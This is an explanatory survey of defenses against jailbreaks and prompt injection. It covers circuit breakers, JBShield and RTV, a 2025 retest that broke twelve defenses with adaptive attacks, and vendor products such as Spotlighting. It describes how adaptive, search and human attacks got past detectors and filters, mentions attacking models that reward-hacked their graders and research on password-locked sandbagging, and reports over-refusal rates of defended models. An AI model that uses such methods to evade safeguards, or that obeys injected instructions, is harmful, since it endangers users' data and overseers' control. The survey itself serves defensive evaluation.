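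Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the model's representations, without changing them, and stop the answer when it detected harm. On Llama 3, the better version of the classifier reduced average attack success across five settings from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The researchers cautioned that the attackers in this test did not know about the classifier. Anthropic later deployed detectors that read internal activations.

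### The original claim

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a Mistral model, using nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests. Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Llama 3's score on a standard test of conversation quality fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. On an adversarially trained Mistral model, the attacks used in its training succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but two other kinds succeeded 60% and 69% of the time.

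Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Eight of the nine attacks never succeeded against it, and the other succeeded 7.9% of the time.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" claimed that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks" and moves away from the cycle of attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The attacks were unseen because the model had not trained on them. Several were white-box attacks run against the defended model itself, which is a harder test than replaying old prompts. But they were existing attacks with their usual objectives, and nobody had redesigned them to defeat circuit breakers.

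The paper states two limits. The defense covers only attempts to get harmful content, so it would not stop someone from making a model mislabel a picture. The tests also focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. With the defense, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests from real users, up from 2.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

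### Tests of the released models

Gray Swan released the code and models, and outside researchers began testing them within days. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar found that refusals on OR-Bench, a different set of harmless prompts, rose from 4% to 38.5%. OR-Bench was designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the rate should be lower for everyday requests, but the result shows that the claim of almost no lost usefulness depended on which harmless prompts the testers chose. Thompson and Sklar also reported that a white-box attack guided by the model's internal activations easily broke the defense, even when the attack text had to be fluent.

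*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) repeated one of the original white-box tests, an embedding attack, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words. The attacker can change these numbers without limit, so a success rate below 100% is a warning sign that the attack is too weak, as it was for image classifiers. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of only 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral, so Schwinn and Geisler suspected this problem in the original test.

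Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's optimizer and starting point, and sampled 20 responses per request, counting a success if any one of them succeeded. The first two changes raised the success rate to 51.7% on Llama 3 and 57.2% on Mistral, and the extra responses raised it to 100% on both. About half of the increase therefore came from a better search and half from more tries. They did no further tuning, and when they checked samples by hand, they found no sign that the automated judge had inflated the result.

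Schwinn and Geisler's result contradicts the original figures, because Zou and colleagues had presented the embedding attack as a stand-in for worst-case attackers. The result is less relevant to everyday use. Both groups describe the attack as unrealistically strong against a model that users can reach only through a company's service. It matters mainly for models with downloadable weights, and someone who wants harmful answers from Llama 3 can already download the original without circuit breakers. The attack also succeeded every time on three models that had no circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler thanked Zou and colleagues for helping with the evaluation.

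### Cygnet as a product

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16, 2024, with Cygnet as one of its two products. Anyone could try Cygnet free on the web or pay to use it through an API. Gray Swan's *Systems online* (2024) described it as "significantly more resilient to powerful forms of attack" than the best existing models, and invited companies that wanted the same for their own models to contact Gray Swan. The announcement did not mention that the paper had limited its claims to single-turn conversations, although web chatbot users usually send more than one message.

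Eleven days later, human testers began attacking Cygnet with Gray Swan's permission. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3, including Cygnet and the released circuit-breaker model. The testers had black-box access through a chat window and could send as many messages as they liked. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes and could not see the others' attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an automated judge agreed that it was one.

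The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against the circuit-breaker model, and their successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the same model. At least one of the six worked on only 8.3% of the requests.

The red-teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of the requests. On the web, Cygnet ended a conversation when it detected harmful content, but through the API the conversation could continue. Li and colleagues excluded successes that came only after the point where the web version would have ended the conversation. Including them would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

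Cygnet did better than the plain circuit-breaker model against automated attacks but worse against people. The group of testers changed between defenses, so the gap between 51.7% and 70.4% may partly reflect differences in their skill. The result still suggests that a ranking based on automated attacks may not hold for human attackers.

| Test of Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Attacker's access | Budget per request | Attack success |
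|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, Zou and colleagues | White-box | One response | 9.6% |
| Embedding attack, Schwinn and Geisler | White-box | 20 responses | 100% |
| Six automated attacks combined, Li and colleagues | Black-box or white-box, one message | Default settings | 8.3% |
| Human red-teamers, Li and colleagues | Black-box chat, many messages | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 51.7% |

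Most of the successful human attacks fall outside the paper's threat model, because Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations and about 92% of the successful attacks across the four defenses took more than one message. The attacks do count against Gray Swan's broader claim about Cygnet as a product, since its customers could hold long conversations with it. The single-turn claim also failed in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers with prompts they had tuned by reinforcement learning.

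The red-teamers also described how the defense would affect ordinary users. One wrote that it controlled the model's answers much more strictly than usual, but certain words turned an answer into gibberish even when the question was legitimate. Several found that the model could not recover after this, so they had to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point.

### Later uses

Gray Swan later ran public red-teaming contests. Its *Latest News* lists a jailbreaking championship in August 2024 with $40,000 in prizes, followed by contests on agents, image inputs and models' internal reasoning. Google DeepMind and Anthropic sponsored one of the agent contests, which had a $170,000 prize pool.

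The company now also sells Cygnal, which monitors AI agents' actions while they run. In *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, Gray Swan promises to keep the defense up to date with information from more than 23,000 red-teamers. This claim is more cautious than the one in the 2024 paper because it assumes that new attacks will keep coming and the defense will have to change with them.

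Researchers also use circuit breakers outside jailbreak defense, to study whether a model could hide an ability from its testers. They train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a recovery method that makes a fixed change to the model's internal activations. The method recovered 99% of the hidden performance from an ordinary locked model, but none from one that also had circuit breakers. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, recovered at most 19%. The robustness claim covers only the fixed changes the researchers tested, and they point out that embedding attacks tailored to each input can still break circuit breakers.

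### JBShield, a detector inside the model

Circuit breakers change a model's representations during training, whereas JBShield reads them as the model processes a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. JBShield is therefore a guard classifier, a separate model or internal detector that flags harmful inputs or outputs. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) presented it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, and argued that earlier defenses had failed to "withstand the test of time" because researchers did not understand how jailbreaks work inside a model.

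In their account, a model still recognizes the harmful content in a jailbreak, but something else in the prompt pushes it to comply. JBShield looks for both. Zhang and colleagues compare the representations of harmful and harmless prompts and take the main direction in which they differ as the toxic concept, $v_t$. The main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts gives the jailbreak concept, $v_j$. For a new prompt with representation $e(x)$, JBShield calculates two scores:

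$$s_t = \cos\big(e(x)-\bar e_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(e(x)-\bar e_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\big),$$

where the barred terms are averages over known examples. It may read the two scores from different layers. It flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A mitigation step then strengthens the toxic concept inside the model and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model recognizes the danger and answers safely.

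Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five models with nine kinds of attack. The detector was right 95% of the time, and mitigation reduced average attack success from 61% to 2%. However, they had calibrated the detector separately for each kind of attack, using 30 examples, and a real defender may not know which kind is coming. On two of the models, the detector also wrongly flagged about 81% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

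The researchers did run adaptive attacks. They modified three existing attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and generated 50 prompts per model with each. None succeeded on Llama 3. The paper reports average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4% across the five models, but its results table implies 3.6% for the first. The paper does not describe the modified attacks in enough detail for others to repeat them.

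### The 2026 break and the rebuilt defense

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) reported a stronger adaptive test on Llama 3. The attacker had white-box access to the model and the detector, and up to 600 rounds of automated optimization to find text to add to each harmful request. An attempt succeeded only if the answer was harmful and JBShield failed to flag the prompt.

JBShield's weak point was that it flagged a prompt only when both its toxic score and its jailbreak score reached their thresholds, so an attacker needed to lower only one. When Derya and Sunar optimized only against the model's tendency to refuse, 6.1% of the resulting prompts succeeded, because JBShield caught nearly all the rest. When they optimized only against the toxic score, 50% succeeded. An attack combining both goals succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the mitigation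 step. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time in the combined attack, but this made no difference.

These percentages leave out requests for which the optimization produced no candidate. Of 100 requests, the combined attack produced 88 candidates and the attack on the toxic score alone produced 94, but each succeeded against the detector 47 times. The combined attack's percentage is higher only because its denominator is smaller. The original paper had reported 0% attack success against the detector on this model. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples still left success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

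Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had found that moving representations along this direction can turn refusals on or off. RTV measures how closely a prompt's representations line up with it at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers, $f(x)$. It then calculates how unusual they are:

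$$M(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)},$$

where $c$ is either the harmless or the harmful group of known prompts, $\mu_c$ is the group's average and $\Sigma_c$ describes its spread. A high score means that the prompt resembles neither group. RTV lets plain harmful requests through, because the model should refuse those itself, and flags prompts that look like neither an ordinary question nor an ordinary harmful request. It needs no examples of jailbreaks.

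With the threshold set for about 5% false positives, RTV caught all 164 prompts produced by the attack on JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81% of them. This was a static test, since the attacker had optimized those prompts against a different detector. Derya and Sunar therefore designed two attacks against RTV, with full knowledge of how it worked and the same limit of 600 rounds. The better one succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many rounds on average as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the attacker's goals, because suppressing a refusal moves the representations away from the harmless-prompt pattern that the attacker has to imitate.

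The 7% figure applies to one type of attack on one model, and it comes from the people who built the defense, as JBShield's 0% did. RTV also did worse than JBShield on three of nine existing attacks, including PAIR, where it caught 58% of prompts compared with JBShield's 77%. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request in natural language and needs only black-box access. An attacker who wanted to avoid RTV could start with PAIR, although the model may still refuse a prompt that RTV misses. Derya and Sunar did not test embedding attacks, which other researchers had already used to get past detectors based on the same kind of distance measure.

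## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

In a study first released in October 2025 and later presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language-model defenses, including circuit breakers, and bypassed all of them. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

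The study has 14 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some attacked defenses that they or their employer had built. Chawin Sitawarin had helped design StruQ, and several authors work for Google, which makes Model Armor. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had already worked on the large retests of image defenses, and the new study likewise argues for testing language-model defenses with adaptive attacks.

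### The twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses into four families.

Prompting defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks outside material so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) adds text that its developers tuned to resist jailbreaks.

Training defenses change the model. Besides circuit breakers, they include StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which both train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for outside data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Meta-SecAlign, whose main version is a modified Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

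Filtering defenses are classifiers that read text going into or out of the main model. Three of the four came from companies. Protect AI, a security firm, published its detector for anyone to download, and Meta released PromptGuard in an open-source security toolkit. Google offers Model Armor as a cloud service and keeps its design private. The fourth, PIGuard, comes from a research paper. All except Model Armor are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and were trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

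Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the same outside data. Summarizing doesn't require actions such as sending an email, so if the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the data as containing hidden instructions.

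### How the attacks worked

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works on the defended system, and uses the most promising to write new ones.

The gradient version calculates changes to the text from the model's gradient, as many attacks on image classifiers do. It is less reliable with language because the attacker has to convert the calculated numbers into the nearest real words. Nasr and colleagues tried it only on RPO.

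In the reinforcement-learning version, a separate language model without safety training writes the attacks. After each attempt, it receives the defended system's response and a score, then tries again. Each test case gets 32 sessions of five rounds, or 160 attempts. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

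The search version of the attack involved no training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate attacks at a time, using a selection of earlier attempts, the system's responses to them, and a separate model's scores from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of candidates. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200.

In the fourth version, people proposed the attacks in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges covering ten models and five defenses. Participants typed in their attacks and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defense was active, so in this respect they had less information than the programs did.

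### Results

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, calendars, travel bookings and office chat. They chose 80 scenarios, each combining a task from the user with a harmful task hidden in the data. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task. The researchers tested RPO and circuit breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, on requests from HarmBench. They tested StruQ and Data Sentinel on versions of the tests used by those defenses' developers.

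In the table, "static" is the result when Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack, which is the same for every defense.

| Family | Defense | Original claim or static test | After adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | As low as 1% claimed, 28% static | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% claimed, 21% static | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Near zero claimed | Bypassed |
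| Training | Circuit breakers | 3.8% claimed | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Near zero claimed | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 2% claimed, 5% static | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% static | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% static | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% static | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% static | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Almost no missed attacks claimed | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
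| Secret knowledge | MELON | 23% static | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that Meta-SecAlign is itself a model and the MELON figures are for Llama 3.3.

Data Sentinel's developers trained it with an adapting attacker in mind and tested it against adaptive attacks, but it never caught the attack used in the retest. The user asked for one kind of text classification (such as whether a review is positive), and the attacker tried to make the model do another (such as whether a message is spam). The model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

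The title of the paper that introduced MELON includes the phrase "provable defense." MELON works only if hidden instructions have the same effect in both runs. The search attack had no information about MELON, but in 76% of scenarios it happened to find text that took effect only in the first run. When the attacker knew MELON's design and aimed for such text directly, the rate rose to 95%.

### What the defenses added

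Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on models with no added defense, which gives a baseline that many robustness claims lack. The first column of figures shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when not under attack. The query figure is the median for scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Attack success, Meta-SecAlign |
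|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 64% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 82% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 84% |

Some of the defenses hardly helped even against the static attack. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor, and 26% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent finished barely half as many ordinary tasks as before, too few for a company to sell it as an assistant. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its small advantage if someone adjusted it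 to block fewer harmless inputs.

The static test had stopped being useful. The static attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defense, so any defense tested on it would have recorded a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini without any defense had a lower attack success rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with six of the seven defenses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits the results for Gemini and Llama but not quite those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced attack success from 75% to 47%. They predict that a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. Small gaps in the table mean little, because there were only 80 scenarios and the search's results vary a lot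 from run to run. For example, Protect AI's detector probably didn't make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, even though the attack success rate rose from 75% to 81%.

### People against programs

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Human attackers were also sometimes quicker, and the best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

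This comparison favors the humans, though, because up to about 500 people worked on each scenario independently, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the search beat the other two. So in 2025 the search was about as good as a strong individual contestant but did much worse than the contestants as a group, and the group's result matters more for a defense that the public can attack.

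Most individual submissions failed, as in the Gray Swan competition. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. MELON made this challenge much harder, but contestants still produced 69 successful injections against it.

By contrast, on five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The contest used just one scenario for PromptGuard, and different people may have entered the two challenges, so these figures don't show that the detector helped attackers, but they also give no sign that it hindered them.

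### Unreliable graders

The programs depend on automatic graders, and the attacking models learned to exploit the graders' mistakes. In the attack on StruQ, the score measured only how likely the defended model was to produce a particular phrase. The attacking model learned to raise the score through repetition, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The higher score was not evidence of StruQ's robustness either way. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

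In the jailbreak tests, the attacker's score included the verdict of HarmBench's own classifier, which is also a language model. An attacker that gets feedback from such a grader can learn to write text that the grader wrongly counts as a success, so a high success rate may partly reflect the grader's errors. The 100% result for circuit breakers is more convincing because human red-teamers had already broken the same defense in 2024, and a person had to confirm each of those successes.

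The AgentDojo results are more reliable, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. But this check sometimes failed during the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

Companies moderate their chatbots' output with classifiers similar to those used for grading, so a weakness that causes grading errors can also let an attacker past a product's filter.

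### How to read the success rates

The adaptive rates in the first table don't rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack to suit each defense and the benchmarks defined success differently. Success meant a harmful answer on HarmBench, a fixed phrase for StruQ, and a harmful action on AgentDojo. PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it safer than circuit breakers at 100%, since PIGuard filters hidden instructions and circuit breakers are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. Choosing the best attack for each defense is still the right way to test a claim that a defense holds in general, since a real attacker would also use whatever worked.

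The study's threat model sets no firm limit on the attacker's effort, and researchers disagree about whether that is fair. In practice, the search attack needed little effort. It typically broke Gemini 2.5 Pro within 13 queries. The most effective filter raised this to 46, but a program could still send that many in minutes.

A stronger objection is that the search had feedback that real attackers may not get. Against the detectors, it received each detector's decision and confidence score after every attempt. An outsider who plants instructions on a web page normally sees neither, and may never learn whether an agent read the page. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an email assistant that withstood more than 6,000 attempts to extract a secret file. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to messages, so most of the attackers got no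 feedback. But the assistant also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model that Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Attackers can sometimes get feedback without querying the target. Anyone can download the Protect AI and PromptGuard detectors and practice on a private copy that gives confidence scores. This works less well when the target also includes a model that the attacker cannot query. *CounterSteer* (2026) examined a contest in which teams had sent identical attack emails to two models with the same defense. Of 307 resubmissions of an email that had worked on one model, 44 (14.3%) also worked on the other. The share ranged from 4.5% when the defense was Spotlighting to 38.9% when it was a language model that judged the emails. Attacks tuned on one system therefore often fail on another, but enough succeed to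 matter if the attacker has many to send.

### What became of the claims

The old static results still describe what happened in those tests, but the retest refutes the broader inference that a defense with a 2% attack success rate on a benchmark would also stop most attempts by someone who set out to beat it. Some of the original papers had encouraged that inference. The circuit-breaker paper claimed protection against powerful unseen attacks, and Data Sentinel's developers specifically claimed that it could withstand adaptive ones.

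Chen and colleagues accepted the result in a September 2026 revision of their paper, which lists Nasr and colleagues' attack among several that still beat Meta-SecAlign and concludes that prompt injection "is not solved". The revision reports that AgentDojo's static attack succeeds 1.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. On a simpler instruction-following test, a gradient attack succeeds 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the unmodified model. *SecAlign* (2024), the paper on Meta-SecAlign's predecessor, had already cautioned that the method was not a complete solution by itself.

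The revised paper is not entirely consistent about robustness. Chen and colleagues still describe the 70-billion-parameter model as robust enough "for secure agentic use", and they license it commercially so that companies can deploy it where security matters. A company that read only the introduction and conclusion could think the model is more robust than the limitations section claims. This inconsistency does not affect their claim to have preserved the model's usefulness. In their tests, Meta-SecAlign completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while the same Llama model trained with the earlier SecAlign method completed only 6.2%.

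Nasr and colleagues compare Meta-SecAlign and the other training defenses with the early forms of image adversarial training that relied on fixed or weak attacks. Some of the researchers who developed Meta-SecAlign have since begun work on adversarial training for prompt injection.

Of the companies whose detectors failed, Meta came closest to responding. On October 31, 2025, three weeks after the study appeared, it published its "Agents Rule of Two", though it did not present the rule as a reply. Meta assumed that nobody can yet detect prompt injections reliably. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should have a human supervising it. This is sensible advice, and it implies that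 developers should not rely on a filter such as PromptGuard for security.

Nasr and colleagues ended their paper hoping that better testing would lead to reliable defenses. Simon Willison (2025), who read the paper alongside Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, did not expect reliable defenses any time soon because the twelve had failed so completely. He thought the results strongly supported the rule.

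Some later papers state their claims more carefully. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defense except secret credentials. *RAISED* (2026) limits its claim to static attacks. It also tested an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper notes that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness." Attacks have also kept improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that stronger attacking models overcome more of the defended models' resistance, and that prompt injection remains unsolved.

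### Layered products

A company seldom relies on one defense, so it might accept all of these results and still argue that several weak layers add up to a strong one. Nasr and colleagues partly tested this by combining Meta-SecAlign with each filter. Adding PIGuard reduced the success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. That is close to what two separate layers should achieve. PIGuard let the attack through in 61% of scenarios on the ordinary Llama model, where the attack otherwise always worked, and

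$$0.96 \times 0.61 \approx 0.59.$$

So combining the layers did help, but each one stopped so few attacks that the combined protection was still poor. To bring the attack success rate below 1% with layers that each let 61% of attacks through, a company would need about ten of them, even if attackers could not find text that passed several at once. The agent would be useless long before that, because adding PIGuard alone reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Meta-SecAlign completed from 73% to 38%.

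This argument applies to layers that all depend on a model recognizing hostile text. A real product may also ask the user before it sends money, restrict which files an agent can open, or suspend an account after repeated attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested none of these measures. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time against Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated office, but the study doesn't show how often they would succeed against Google's customers, whose products may have these other protections.

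The study also left out agents that plan all their actions before they read any outside data. In most of the chosen scenarios, hidden instructions could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Five of the study's authors helped create CaMeL, the best-known design of this type. The researchers had a fair reason to leave it out, and they note that such agents can handle only some tasks, because many jobs require an agent to decide what to do next based on what it has just read. But the finding that every defense failed applies only to the kinds of defense they tested.

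Later work supports the distinction between asking a model to protect itself and restricting it from outside. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to extract secrets from nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually leaked them. The only setup that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. This is encouraging for secrets, because developers can specify in advance exactly what must not get out. It is much harder to write such a check for a misleading summary or an email to the wrong person.

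Controls that check an agent's actions could cover more of those cases. Their reported attack success rates are low, as were those of the twelve defenses before October 2025. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker knows the controls' rules and optimizes against them. It says that nobody yet knows whether the controls would pass.

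## Prompt-injection defenses in Microsoft, Meta and Google products

Microsoft, Meta and Google have each published research on stopping prompt injection and then released defenses based on it. Microsoft gives developers a way to mark untrusted text, Meta released a specially trained model, and Google added checks to its Chrome browser. Engineers at all three companies now assume that some attacks will get through and try to limit what a hijacked agent can do, though the announcements for customers are sometimes less cautious.

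### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions of this way of marking outside text, which they developed at Microsoft:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so "in the winter" might become "in^the^winter".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

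In each version, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The method needs no training, so a developer can add it to any model.

To test Spotlighting, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model replied with the keyword alone, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword did not count. They used three OpenAI models and reported that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% "with minimal impact on task efficacy".

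For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the low attack rates and the preserved task performance in this claim come from different versions of the method. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks, but attacks still succeeded 3.1% of the time when it summarized documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced these rates to 0.0% and 1.8%, but the model often misread the encoded text and did much worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4 read encoded text well, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

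This was a static test of one simple kind of attack. Hines and colleagues did consider an attacker who had read the developer's instructions, but only in theory. They advise against delimiting because such an attacker could copy the delimiters, and suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, the attacker guesses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{N^k},$$

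or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. This protects against a forged marker, but not against wording that the model obeys despite the marker. In the 2025 retest by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search found text that got past Spotlighting in 99% of scenarios.

Hines and colleagues compare their method, Spotlighting, to old telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same line. Engineers gave the control signals their own frequencies, which prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Language models have no such channel, and Hines and colleagues acknowledge that Spotlighting is not perfectly secure without one.

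### How Microsoft presented Spotlighting to customers

Microsoft announced Spotlighting to customers the same month the paper appeared. On March 28, Zarfati (2024), a coauthor of the paper, described it as a technique to "reduce the risk" of indirect attacks, a weaker claim than the paper's. Another Microsoft article called Spotlighting "a powerful technique to neutralize poisoned content".

Microsoft later added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields, its guard classifier for prompt attacks, in a preview on its Azure AI Foundry platform. The announcement repeated the drop in attack success from over 50% to below 2% but did not mention that the attacks had only asked for a keyword. It also told developers that Spotlighting could detect suspicious instructions and "block unsafe content before it reaches the model". The method in the paper marks every document, sends it to the model and relies on the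 model to ignore any instructions inside, so it neither detects instructions nor blocks content.

In its product documentation, Microsoft is more modest and recommends Spotlighting to developers who need "an additional defense layer" beyond detection. The feature is still in preview and off by default. It encodes documents in base64, which makes the text about a third longer and can push a large document over the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its replies, which can confuse users. The documentation omits the paper's warning that less capable models misread encoded text.

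### An early test of eight defenses

In March 2025, several months before Nasr and colleagues' larger study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) tested eight defenses. One put delimiters around outside text, much like the simplest version of Spotlighting. The others included detectors, warnings, paraphrasing and extra training. In 100 test cases with agents built on two small open models, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense.

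One of the two agents, built on Llama 3, had seemed safe before the adaptive attacks because the original attacks succeeded against it only 9% of the time, even with no defense. The detectors also did much worse against the adaptive attacks. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

The attackers had white-box access to both the agents and the defenses, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant would not normally have. The result therefore shows that these defenses are not robust by themselves, but it does not show how often attacks on products succeed.

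### Microsoft's fixed blocks

Microsoft (2025) explained in July how it protects its own products from prompt injection. It divides defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic. Microsoft wrote that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections", and that it designs systems so that a successful injection does not harm customers.

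The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in which hidden instructions could make an assistant's answer load an image from an attacker's server. The request for the image carried the user's private data, and the user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft blocked this route for data to leave the system, and then blocked similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. The fix did not depend on the model recognizing the hidden instructions.

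Microsoft also limits what its assistants, such as Copilot, can access and do. An organization can stop Copilot from using files with certain sensitivity labels. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

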